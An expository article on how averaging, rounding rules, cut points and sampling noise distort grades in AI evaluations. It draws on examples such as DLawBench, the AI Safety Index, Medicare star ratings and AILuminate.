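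Dev and colleagues ran each method once, at temperature 0, so their results do not contradict the forum post's claim about consistency. They also do not show that averaging sub-scores is always less accurate. The weights came from artificial examples and may have suited the real ones poorly. The experts gave each essay one overall score under a holistic rubric, which may have favoured the method that did the same. Still, an evaluator who splits a rubric to reduce noise has to check the new scores against human judgements.

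### What an average hides

A system that scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same composite score, 4.2, as one that scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. If the 1 is for safety, the first system may be unfit for use, but any grade based on the composite will be the same for both.

A fall from 5 to 1 on one dimension lowers the composite by 0.8 points if there are five equally weighted dimensions, but by only 0.2 if there are 20. Adding dimensions to reduce noise therefore also makes a serious failure on any one of them harder to see.

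*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps one important dimension out of the average for this kind of reason. The benchmark has LLMs act as lawyers, interviewing a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writing a legal memo. Two composites measure how well each model gathers information and how well it reasons. A separate score, Fidelity, is the share of the memo's claims that the consultation supports. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on gathering information (0.596 against 0.566) but lower on Fidelity (0.741 against 0.876).

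Even a composite of two scores can hide a weakness. GLM-5.1 scored 0.563 for gathering information, which is the average of 0.766 for covering the facts of the case and 0.360 for asking the questions that legal experts considered necessary.

### Mean, median and minimum

An evaluator worried about hidden weaknesses could report the lowest sub-score instead of the mean. Another option is the median, the middle of the five scores when sorted. The table compares them for the five-dimension example, with independent sub-scores and the pattern of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s given earlier.

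| Summary | Average over many runs | Standard deviation | Result for 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.40 | 0.36 | 4.2 |
| Median | 3.38 | 0.52 | 5 |
| Minimum | 2.54 | 0.53 | 1 |

The minimum reveals the weak dimension, but it is biased downward. Every dimension in the example has an expected score of 3.4, yet the minimum averages 2.54 because it is always the score that chance pushed lowest. The minimum is 3 or more only if none of the five scores is a 2. Each score has a 12% chance of being a 2, so the probability of this is 0.88⁵, or 53%. It falls to 28% with ten dimensions and 8% with twenty. The same system would therefore tend to score lower on an evaluation with more dimensions.

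The bias in the minimum is greatest when the dimensions are about equally strong. If one dimension is far weaker than the rest, it comes last in nearly every run, so the minimum is close to that dimension's expected score. Correlation between sub-scores also reduces the bias, because scores that move together are less likely to include one unusually low score, though the same correlation makes the mean noisier. Averaging each sub-score over several runs before taking the minimum reduces the bias too.

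The median is noisier than the mean here and does not reflect the weak dimension, but one extreme score can't move it far. If a judge misreads one answer and gives a 1 instead of about 3.4, the mean falls by almost half a point, while the median changes little or not at all. The median is therefore better suited to combining several judges' scores for the same thing, where an outlier is often a mistake, than to combining sub-dimensions, where a low outlier may be the most important result.

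### Median and mean in DLawBench

Zhang and colleagues take the median of scores from three judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores depend on many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the lawyer asked for a certain document. If two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because it works like a majority vote, whereas 0.67 matches no judge's verdict.

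Three judges scored each of 168,383 observations on a scale from 0 to 1. The median and mean of their scores differed by more than 0.05 in about half of the observations for asking the right questions and for resolving the legal issues, the measures that demand the most professional judgement. For the other measures, the share was between 26% and 31%. The largest difference was 0.333, which occurs, for example, when two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0.

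The comparison shows that the two rules often disagree, but it doesn't show which is better, because that depends on the purpose. Suppose each judge independently has a 70% chance of accepting an answer. The mean of three verdicts is 0.70 on average, an unbiased estimate of how often judges accept the answer. The median is 1 whenever at least two judges accept, which happens 78% of the time. If the answer deserves acceptance, the median gives the right verdict more often than a single judge does. If the chance of acceptance is only 30%, the median averages 0.22, so the median separates strong and weak answers more than the mean does.

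DLawBench also uses the mean for some models and the median for others. Judges do not score models from their own company, so models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have only two judges and get the mean of the two scores. All other models get the median of three. On legal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.433 with the mean and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.424 with the median. Switching from the median to the mean changes the score for a single legal reasoning observation by 0.038 on average, up or down. Much of this may cancel over hundreds of cases, but the 0.009 gap between the two models is small enough that the difference in rules and judges could account for it.

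## Rounding rules and cut points

In the five-dimension example with independent sub-scores, the composite score has a standard deviation of 0.36 across runs. How much this noise changes the grade depends on the rounding rule and on how close the expected score is to a cut point.

### Four rounding rules

Rounding to the nearest whole number requires a separate rule for composites exactly halfway between two grades. The rule most people learn at school rounds halves up, so 2.5 becomes 3. Another common rule rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4.

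Some evaluators round down to the highest grade the composite has fully reached, so a 3.8 is still a 3. Rounding twice usually happens by accident, as when one person publishes 3.46 as 3.5 and another rounds that to 4, although 3.46 is closer to 3.

| Rule | 2.5 | 3.46 | 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, halves up | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearest, halves to even | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Down to the highest grade reached | 2 | 3 | 3 |
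| Twice, halves up each time | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The even-number rule exists because always rounding halves up can raise averages over time. Five final digits (5 to 9) round up and only four (1 to 4) round down, as NIST (2019) explains in its rounding guidance for measurement laboratories. NIST prefers the even-number rule where numbers ending in 5 are common. On a five-point scale, however, the rule never rounds a tie to 3, because 2.5 goes to 2 and 3.5 goes to 4.

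Janson (2025), in *Rounding of discrete variables*, points out that ties cannot occur when the evaluator averages an odd number of whole-number scores, so the first two rules always agree in the five-dimension example. With an even number *k* of scores, ties are possible. If all the possible fractions are equally common, rounding halves up raises the average grade by 1/(2*k*), which is 0.25 for two scores, 0.125 for four and 0.05 for ten.

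An evaluator may not know which rule their software applies. Dickinson (2013), in *Document round half to even rule for floats*, confirms that Python 3's rounding function rounds ties to the nearest even number by design, whereas Python 2.7's rounded them away from zero. *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a message to Python's developers, shows that JavaScript rounds 2.5 to 3. A composite of 2.5 therefore becomes 2 in Python 3 and 3 in JavaScript.

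Rounding down can also produce wrong results, because tiny errors in computer arithmetic can leave a score just below a cut point it should have reached. For example, (0.1 + 0.7) × 10 gives 7.999999999999999, which rounds down to 7. An evaluator can avoid this by counting whole points. With five sub-scores, a composite of 4.0 corresponds to a total of 20 points, and a computer stores whole numbers of this size exactly.

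### The chance of crossing a cut point

Let μ be the expected score, σ the standard deviation of the composite across runs, and *c* the cut point. Under the normal approximation,

probability of a composite at or above *c* = 1 − Φ((*c* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. In the example, (3.5 − 3.4)/0.36 is 0.28, and 1 − Φ(0.28) is 0.39. So 39% of runs earn a 4 or, very rarely, a 5, although the expected score would round to 3.

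The probability of landing in the grade between cut points *a* and *b* is Φ((*b* − μ)/σ) − Φ((*a* − μ)/σ). *Expected Classification Accuracy* (Rudner, 2005) uses this formula for school tests, with the student's true score as μ and the standard error of measurement as σ.

The table gives the chance of a score of 4 or higher, with halves rounded up, for three amounts of noise. The largest amount of noise, 0.62, applies to the example when the sub-scores have a correlation of 0.5.

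| Expected score | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.36 | σ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | under 0.1% | 8% | 21% |
| 3.2 | 0.1% | 20% | 31% |
| 3.4 | 16% | 39% | 44% |
| 3.6 | 84% | 61% | 56% |
| 3.8 | 99.9% | 80% | 69% |

The chance that a run's score crosses a cut point depends on how many standard deviations the expected score is from it. About 16% of runs cross when the expected score is one standard deviation below the cut point, and 2.3% cross when it is two below. When grades are one point wide, every expected score between 1.5 and 4.5 is within half a point of a cut point, which is only 1.4 standard deviations when σ is 0.36. Even a system with an expected score of 3.0, in the middle of its grade, gets a 2 or a 4 in about one run in six.

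The formula needs a small adjustment when a possible composite lies exactly on the cut point. Suppose the evaluator rounds down, so a 4 requires a composite of 4.0. Putting 4.0 into the formula gives a 5% chance of a 4 or higher, but the exact chance for the pattern of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s given earlier is 8%. The formula gives too low a figure because the bell curve counts only half of the runs that score exactly 4.0. Using 3.9, half-way between 4.0 and the next composite below it, gives the correct 8%. A cut point of 3.5 needs no adjustment because it is already half-way between the possible composites 3.4 and 3.6.

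### Moving the cut point

An evaluator who worries about failing good systems by chance might lower the cut point. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, calculated the effect of this in a simulated 50-item test with a single pass mark. The test was highly reliable, but it failed 8.5% of the students whose true score was above the pass mark and passed 15.8% of those whose true score was below it.

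Lowering the pass mark reduced the first figure to 4.6% and raised the second to 23.8%. The overall share of students classified correctly fell from 88.5% to 87.5%. Rudner calls it misguided to lower a pass mark to allow for error in scores, because a score is as likely to be too high as too low. An adjustment can make sense if the people who set the pass mark are unsure where it belongs, or if failing a good candidate is much worse than passing a weak one.

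Adding ten items designed to be most informative near the pass mark worked better, reducing both kinds of error and raising the share of correct classifications to 91.7%.

### How chance and rounding add up

The gap between a published grade and the expected score has two parts:

grade − expected score = (composite − expected score) + (grade − composite)

The difference between a system's grade and its expected score comes partly from chance and partly from rounding. If a system with an expected score of 3.4 scores 3.6 on one run, its grade is 4, which is 0.6 above the expected score. Chance contributes 0.2 of this difference and rounding contributes 0.4.

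| Composite | Grade | Chance | Rounding | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3.2 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3.4 | 3 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3.6 | 4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3.8 | 4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

A grade of 4 overstates this system's score by 0.6, and a grade of 3 understates it by 0.4. A reader who sees only the grade can't tell how much of the error came from rounding. Publishing the composite score next to the grade would remove the rounding error and show how close the run was to a cut point.

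### The argument that rounding errors cancel

In the example, rounding barely changes the average over many runs because it raises some scores and lowers others. About 39% of runs are 0.6 too high and about 60% are 0.4 too low. With the rare 2s and 5s included, the average grade is about 3.39, compared with an expected score of 3.4.

The errors cancel because the noise spreads the runs over both grades. Without noise, every run would score 3.4 and earn a 3, and more runs would not bring the average grade closer to 3.4. With a standard deviation of 0.1, 16% of runs earn a 4 and 84% earn a 3, so the average grade is 3.16. Audio engineers use the same effect when they add a little noise to a signal before rounding it, a technique called dithering.

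An (2021), in *Sample variance of rounded variables*, derives exact formulas for the average of rounded values. When the composites follow a bell curve and σ is not too small, the formula for the average grade is very close to

average grade ≈ μ − sin(2πμ) × exp(−2π²σ²)/π

with the angle in radians. The last factor shrinks very quickly as σ grows. At a σ of 0.36 the average grade is never more than about 0.025 from the expected score, whatever that score is, and at 0.5 never more than about 0.002. An concludes that rounding errors behave like independent noise unless the spread of the scores is much smaller than the rounding unit.

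The table shows what happens for an expected score of 3.4. The last column gives the typical error of the grade from one run.

| σ of the composite | Average grade over many runs | Typical error of one grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 3.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.36 | 3.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 3.40 | 0.68 |

More noise makes the average of many grades more accurate but each single grade less accurate, so the objection holds only for someone who averages many grades. At a σ of 0.36, the typical error is 0.36 for an unrounded composite and 0.50 for a grade, so rounding nearly doubles the mean squared error.

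Rudner's 2005 paper analyses a ten-item reading test for eighth-grade students in Maryland, with five score categories. Rudner calculated that about 81% of students would land in the category that matched their true score. Halving the standard error would raise that share to 91%, and halving it again would raise it only to 95%. Yet even without these improvements, the share of students in each category would be off by no more than half a percentage point, because the students placed too high would nearly balance those placed too low. The testing agency knew that individual scores were not accurate enough and published only group results. A grade from one run of one AI system is like an individual student's score.

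Errors from rounding down do not cancel over many runs. In the example with independent sub-scores, a system with an expected score of 3.4 would get a 3 in 84% of runs, a lower grade in 8% and a higher grade in 8%. This is more stable than rounding to the nearest grade, because 3.4 lies near the middle of the band from 3.0 to 3.8. But the average grade is 3.0, and more runs would not move it towards 3.4. In general, Janson's formulas give an average drop of 1/2 − 1/(2*k*) for the mean of *k* whole-number scores if all its possible fractional parts are equally common, which is 0.4 for five scores. The drop misleads readers if they take a 3 as an estimate of the score, but not if they know it means "at least 3".

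Repeated rounding down can cause much larger errors. In 1982 the Vancouver Stock Exchange introduced a share index that started at 1,000. Its computers recalculated the index thousands of times a day and dropped every digit after the third decimal place each time. After 22 months the index stood at about 525, and a recalculation with proper rounding put it at about 1,099.

Rounding twice also shifts results upward, because it lowers the real cut point from 3.5 to 3.45. This can't affect an average of five whole numbers, which has at most one decimal place, but it can affect an average over many items. If the expected score is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, rounding twice raises the chance of a 4 from 16% to 31%.

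### Rounding before averaging

Sub-scores are often averages themselves, for instance over several judges or items. Suppose a system's five sub-scores are 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 2.6. Their average is 3.32, which rounds to 3. If the evaluator rounds each sub-score first, they become 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The average is then 3.8, which rounds to 4.

Rounding the sub-scores first can also reverse a ranking. A second system that scores 3.4 on all five dimensions has a higher composite than the first, 3.4 against 3.32. But each of its sub-scores rounds down to 3, so it gets a 3 while the first system gets a 4.

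Rounding usually changes the average by less than this. If a sub-score is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, its rounding error has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29. Averaging five independent errors of this size reduces the standard deviation to 0.13. The error in the example above is larger because four of the five rounding errors are +0.5.

This pattern can easily arise when each sub-score is the average of two judges' whole-number scores. Any fraction is exactly a half, so rounding halves up never lowers a sub-score. If half of the sub-scores end in .5, rounding them before averaging raises the composite by 0.25 on average, however many dimensions there are. NIST advises laboratories not to round intermediate values, which for a composite score means averaging first and rounding once at the end. BenGER has a version of the same problem because it converts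 each legal solution to a grade before averaging, although there a single solution's grade is meaningful in itself.

### Half-way labels in the ELLIPSE essays

Rounding also affects the human scores that researchers use to check judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a test on 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by school students learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. The researchers averaged the two ratings, rounded halves up and used the result as the correct answer, or label.

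The two raters gave the same level 51.4% of the time and usually differed by one level otherwise. As a result, 725 of the 1,548 averages, or 46.8%, fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rounding up added half a level to each of these, which raised the average label by 0.23 of a level.

The researchers then checked how rounding halves down would change the judges' accuracy. Three of the judges are LLMs. The other two, Jev and Decider, are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. "Choice" takes the most probable level as the classifier's answer, and "Score" takes the probability-weighted average of the levels, rounded to a whole level.

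| Judge | Accuracy, halves up | Accuracy, halves down | Accuracy where no rounding was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev Choice | 13.4% | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% | 29.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev Score | 15.3% | 34.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% | 57.6% | 45.7% |
| Decider Choice | 47.1% | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| Decider Score | 51.0% | 61.8% | 64.0% |

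The judges' verdicts are the same in the first two columns, but measured accuracy roughly doubled for the first five judges. Jev Choice moved ahead of Luna, and Decider Choice moved ahead of Decider Score, though both gaps are small. Every judge's accuracy rose because all of them tended to score the essays lower than the human raters did, so lowering the labels brought the correct answers closer to the judges' scores.

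Gemini's accuracy on the half-way essays depends heavily on the rounding rule. It assigned the upper of the two levels 12% of the time and, as the accuracy figures imply, the lower one about 71% of the time, matching one of the two human raters in both cases. The halves-up rule counts the 12% as correct and the 71% as errors, and the halves-down rule does the reverse.

The rounding rule can change whether a judge appears too strict. On average, Decider Choice scored the essays 0.46 of a level too low when halves were rounded up, but almost exactly right when they were rounded down. Compared with the unrounded averages, its scores were 0.23 of a level too low.

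Neither rounding rule is correct, since two raters who choose 3 and 4 have not agreed on either level. The higher accuracies from rounding halves down are therefore not a better estimate of the judges' quality. Most judges really were stricter than the raters, and all but the two Decider versions scored at least half a level below even the unrounded averages. Measuring each judge's distance from the unrounded average avoids the choice of rule.

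The researchers also rounded halves to even in Jev Score's answers but up in the human labels. This made little difference, because only 27 of Jev Score's 3,414 answers across all the essay and dialogue tests were exact halves, and the two rules disagreed on 12 of them. Exact halves are rare when a score can take almost any value but very common when it is the average of two whole numbers.

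## Three published ratings and their grade boundaries

Rounding and chance affect results near a cut point in published ratings such as the letter grades a nonprofit gives AI companies and the US government's star ratings for health insurance. They can also affect grades from AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots by comparing them with a reference system.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies on their safety practices. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven expert reviewers assessed nine companies in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The reviewers studied evidence on 37 indicators, decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved, and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered.

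Each letter has a numerical value: 3.0 for a B, 2.7 for a B−, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, and so on down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, averaged the six domain scores to get a composite, and turned the composite into an overall letter.

The institute calls these values grade boundaries, and all the published grades are consistent with rounding down to them. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although it is much closer to a B−, and OpenAI's 2.28 became a C although it is only 0.02 below a C+. The table compares these results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with two calculations from the July figures.

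| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score rounded to the nearest grade | Average of the July domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, C+ | B− | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08, C | 2.01, C | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.10, D | 1.32, D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 1.12, D | 0.88, D− | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, D− | 0.87, D− | D | 0.68 |
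| xAI | 1.17, D | 0.65, F | D− | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02, D | 0.47, F | D− | 0.23 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33, F | F | 0.12 |

Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised six of the nine grades in July. It would also have changed two of the institute's main findings. The institute reports that no company scored above a C+ in either edition, but Anthropic would have received a B− both times. The institute also reports three failing companies, one each from the US, China and Europe. Only Mistral, the European one, would still have failed, with a score of 0.33, just below the 0.35 that would round to a D−.

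The institute's results section lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, but the table directly below gives the company a C. The C+ may be left over from the December edition, or someone may have rounded the score to the nearest grade.

### A fall of 0.03

OpenAI lost its C+ because its composite fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's composite fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but the company kept its C. The institute marks OpenAI's grade with the same downward arrow as xAI's, although xAI's composite fell by 0.52.

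A change of 0.03 is also hard to attribute to anything OpenAI did. Between the two editions, two of the eight reviewers left the panel and a new one joined. If one member of a seven-person panel grades every domain one step lower than their predecessor would have, the composite falls by about 0.05. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's letter grades rose in two domains, including current harms, fell in three and stayed the same in one, and these changes largely cancelled out, leaving the 0.03 difference.

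Readers can't recover the composite from the published domain letters. Anthropic's letters are C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, which average 2.55, but its composite is 2.66. For all nine companies, the letters average between 0.06 and 0.31 below the composite. We would expect this if the institute also rounds the domain scores down to get the letters. Rounding to the nearest letter can't explain gaps as large as those for Meta and Z.ai. The institute evidently averages the unrounded domain scores and rounds only the result, which avoids the errors of rounding before averaging. But anyone who tracks OpenAI by its letters will calculate a fall of 0.12 between editions, four times the fall in its composite.

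The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a standard error or find out how much the composite depends on who sits on the panel. The reviewers disagreed in places. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

As an invented example, suppose seven reviewers grade OpenAI in all six domains, and their grades in each domain have a standard deviation of 0.5. If all 42 grades are independent, the composite has a standard error of 0.5/√42, or 0.08. If OpenAI's expected score is 2.28, about 40% of such panels would give it at least a C+. If each reviewer is instead equally strict or lenient in every domain, the panel has only seven independent opinions. The standard error is then 0.5/√7, or 0.19, and the chance of at least a C+ is 46%. The institute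 could publish the real standard deviations without revealing who gave which grade.

### A health insurance contract that scored 3.749565

Medicare, the US health programme for elderly and disabled people, lets patients choose plans from private insurers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme and rates each insurer contract from 1 to 5 stars in half-star steps. Contracts with at least 4 stars qualify for a bonus. In the 2025 ratings, contract H3655, held by the insurer Elevance Health, scored 3.749565. It needed 3.75 for 4 stars, so it received 3.5 stars.

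Elevance sued CMS and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), in Elevance v. Kennedy. The company said errors in the 2025 ratings could cost it $375 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elevance Seeks Quick End to Medicare Rating Suit Against HHS* (2025).

Paul Diver, a statistician working for Elevance, explains the calculation in a declaration in Elevance Health and HHS's *Joint Appendix* (2025). CMS scores a contract on up to 40 measures, such as the rate of breast cancer screening and the number of complaints, and converts each result to a whole number of stars. It then takes a weighted average. The weights for H3655 added up to 102 and its weighted stars to 372:

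372/102 + 0.1 + 0.002506 = 3.749565

The 0.1 is a reward for high and consistent ratings, and the 0.002506 adjusts for the share of low-income and disabled patients. One more star on one of the lowest-weighted measures would have added 1/102, or about 0.0098, enough for 4 stars overall.

Chance affects the rating because CMS uses a random procedure to set the cut points for most measures. CMS uses a program to find natural gaps in the scores of all the contracts and places the cut points there. To make the cut points more stable, CMS randomly divides the contracts into ten groups, runs the program ten times with a different group left out each time, and averages the results. The division depends on a random seed, which CMS always sets to 8675309.

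A different seed moves the cut points slightly. A contract close to one of them can then gain or lose a star on that measure, even though its patients' care hasn't changed. In Diver's example, a score changes from 3.749565 to 3.769173 because of the seed alone. The second score is what H3655 would get with 374 weighted stars instead of 372, and it rounds to 4.

### The argument for rounding twice

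Federal regulations require CMS to round to the nearest half star by "traditional rounding rules". Elevance argued that CMS should first round the score to two decimal places, which gives 3.75, and then round that to 4. Diver supported this, arguing that chance variation in the scores is on the order of 0.01, so further decimals overstate their precision. He also argued that using two decimals would soften the "cliff" at 3.75, where a difference of 0.000001 can change the rating by half a star.

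The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the government on August 18, 2025, rejecting Elevance's method as double rounding (*Opinion & Order*, 2025). The score, 3.749565, is closer to 3.5 (0.249565 away) than to 4 (0.250435 away).

Elevance replied that CMS rounds twice too, because its spreadsheet first rounds to six decimals. The judge considered this a matter of display. The judge added that even if CMS did round this way, it could affect only scores from 3.7499995 up to the cut point.

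The judge pointed out that Elevance's rule would only move the cliff. A score of 3.745000000 would earn 4 stars and a score of 3.744999999 would earn 3.5, though they differ by only one billionth. "No matter what digit one rounds to, imprecision is inevitable," the judge wrote. This is mathematically correct, because any rule that turns a fine scale into a few grades has boundaries, and scores can fall just above or below them.

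Diver's figures show that rounding twice has the same effect as lowering every cut point by 0.005. About 1% of possible scores would get a higher rating and none would get a lower one. Fewer contracts would be rated lower than they deserve, which Diver presented as an advantage, but more would be rated higher than they deserve. Rudner found the same trade-off when lowering a pass mark.

### Which distance matters

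Diver also noted that H3655 missed 4 stars by only 0.000435, far less than the 0.01 of chance variation. HHS replied in its *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the relevant distance is the 0.249565 between the score and 3.5. The court agreed and concluded that the difference due to rounding was much greater than the statistical uncertainty.

The distance to 3.5 measures how much rounding changed the score, not how easily chance could have changed the rating. A score of 3.51 is only 0.01 from 3.5, no more than the uncertainty, yet it would have to rise by 0.24 to earn another half star. The court's comparison therefore makes a rating look more secure the closer its score is to a cut point, when it is actually less secure.

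The chance of a different rating depends on the score's distance from 3.75. If the contract's expected score is 3.749565 and its standard error is 0.01, the score is 0.0435 standard errors below 3.75, and the normal formula gives a 48% chance of 4 stars. But Diver meant the 0.01 only as an order of magnitude. When he repeated the calculation with 100 different seeds, the standard deviation averaged about 0.030 across contracts. Using 0.030 raises the chance only to 49%, because a score this close to a cut point is almost equally likely to land on either side.

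The actual chance appears to be much lower. RAND, a research organisation that works on the ratings for CMS, repeated the calculation with 1,000 seeds. H3655 received 3.5 stars with 85% of the seeds and 4 stars with 15%.

Part of the gap between 48% and 15% exists because the scores move in steps. If the two additions stay the same, the next possible score above 3.749565 is 3.759369. The adjustment for steps described earlier puts the cut point halfway between these two scores, and a standard error of 0.01 then gives a 31% chance. The formula also assumes that the published score equals the average over all seeds, which nobody can know from one seed. With a standard deviation of 0.030, a bell curve would give 15% if the average were about 3.72, which would mean the usual seed gave Elevance a score slightly above that average. Alternatively, most seeds may leave the contract's score unchanged.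 HHS reported only the ratings from RAND's test, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

RAND's 15% is the best available estimate of the effect of the seed, because RAND counted actual outcomes. Diver replied that 15% is above the 5% and 10% thresholds common in significance tests. That supports his claim that chance could have changed the rating, but 3.5 stars was by far the more likely result. The 15% does not include other sources of chance. For example, some measures come from patient surveys, and RAND did not test what would happen if other patients had answered.

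### Two summaries of the same instability

The two sides' figures for all contracts give very different impressions. Diver found that 132 of 521 contracts (25%) received two different ratings over 100 seeds. RAND found that, on average, a contract received its published rating in 92.4% of seeds, which HHS described as strong stability.

Both figures can be right. A contract counts towards Diver's 25% even if only one seed in 100 changes its rating. RAND's average includes many contracts far from any cut point, whose ratings hardly ever change, so it is a poor guide to a contract as close to one as H3655. RAND's test was also more complete, because it recalculated the thresholds for the reward and the measures of year-on-year improvement for each seed, which Diver didn't have the data to do.

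In RAND's test, 45 contracts had a published rating that differed from their most common rating. It was half a star too high for 24 of them and half a star too low for 21. CMS could remove most of this noise by averaging over many seeds, but rounding twice would not reduce it.

The error in the court's comparison does not mean the ruling was legally wrong. The court had to decide whether CMS had followed its regulations and acted reasonably, not whether 3.5 stars was the statistically best rating. It had other grounds, including the wording of the rounding rule and the chance variation that would remain under Elevance's proposal.

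### AILuminate and its reference system

CMS sets the cut points for its measures by comparing insurers with one another. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also grades on a relative scale. It tests chatbots with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A group of LLMs then judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's safety standard.

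A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard, so lower is better. The overall grade is based on all the answers pooled, not on an average of the 12 hazard grades, so a hazard with more prompts counts for more. Pooling can hide a weak result on one hazard, just as averaging can.

Except for the top grade, the result depends on a ratio:

ratio = system's violation rate / reference system's violation rate

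| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the standard |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It takes the two best-scoring of these systems and uses the higher of their violation rates as the reference rate, so at least two such systems always earn a Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so a chatbot's grade could drop even if its answers got no worse.

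Both rates in the ratio contain sampling error. Suppose a chatbot gives 140 violating answers to 10,000 prompts and the reference gives 100. The ratio is 1.4, a Good, with the cut point for Fair at 1.5. If the answers are independent, the chatbot's rate has a standard error of about 8.4% of its value, and the reference's rate one of about 10%. For a ratio of two independent estimates, these relative errors combine approximately as

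√(0.084² + 0.10²) = 0.13

The ratio therefore has a standard error of about 0.13 × 1.4, or 0.18. If the true ratio is 1.4, the chance of a Fair rating is about 29%. It would be 20% if MLCommons knew the reference rate exactly. The actual standard error may be somewhat smaller, because both systems answer the same prompts and an unusually difficult set could raise both rates together.

The reference's error also affects every chatbot at once. If the reference system did well by chance, every ratio is too high and every chatbot near a cut point is more likely to get a worse grade. Choosing the two best-scoring systems makes this more likely, although taking the worse of the two partly offsets the effect.

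### Errors by the judges

Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, the randomness of the chatbot's answers, and mistakes by the judges. Based on what they have observed, they think the judges' mistakes are the largest source. MLCommons designed its group of judges to miss as few violating answers as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless ones. The measured violation rates are therefore probably too high.

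Ghosh and colleagues argue that comparing chatbots with a reference substantially reduces the effect of judging errors on grades, because the reference's score has the same bias. This works well when judges miss violations but less well when they flag harmless answers. Suppose the true violation rates are 2% for a chatbot and 1% for the reference, which gives a ratio of 2 and a grade of Fair. If the judges miss a fifth of the violating answers, the measured rates are 1.6% and 0.8%, and the ratio is still 2. If they instead flag 2% of the harmless answers, the measured rates are 3.96% and 2.98%, the ratio falls to 1.33, and the chatbot is graded Good.

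Wrongly flagged answers push the ratio towards 1 because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. This also raises the ratio of chatbots that are safer than the reference. With the same judges, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.4% would have a measured ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.4, and would be graded Good instead of Very Good. The top grade, Excellent, has no reference to offset the bias. A perfectly safe chatbot would have a measured rate of 2%, twenty times the limit for that grade. The 2% is invented, but when AILuminate's judges make mistakes, they tend to flag harmless answers.

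To show how the judges' errors affect grades, Ghosh and colleagues use the judges' error rates to calculate an upper and a lower bound for each chatbot's score. They warn that the band between them can span several grades and is wider for chatbots with more violating answers. The band covers only the judges' errors, not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts or the randomness of the chatbot's answers.

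## Comparing systems on one run, and reporting the best run

In the five-dimension example with independent sub-scores, two identical systems with an expected score of 3.4 get different grades in about 48% of comparisons based on one run each. Each system gets a 3 in about 60% of runs and a 4 in about 39%, so the chance that one gets a 3 and the other a 4 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.39, or 47%. The rare 2s and 5s account for the rest. Readers tend to conclude that the system with the higher grade is better, even though identical systems get different grades this often.

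### Why a difference is noisier than either score

Comparing the composite scores avoids the rounding but not the noise. If one system is lucky and the other is unlucky, both errors widen the gap between them. For two independent runs, the variances therefore add up even though the evaluator subtracts the scores:

variance of (score A − score B) = variance of score A + variance of score B

In the example, each score has a variance of 0.128, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √0.256, or 0.51, compared with 0.36 for a single score. The scores of two identical systems differ by 0.6 or more in about a third of comparisons, and by 1.0 or more in about 8%.

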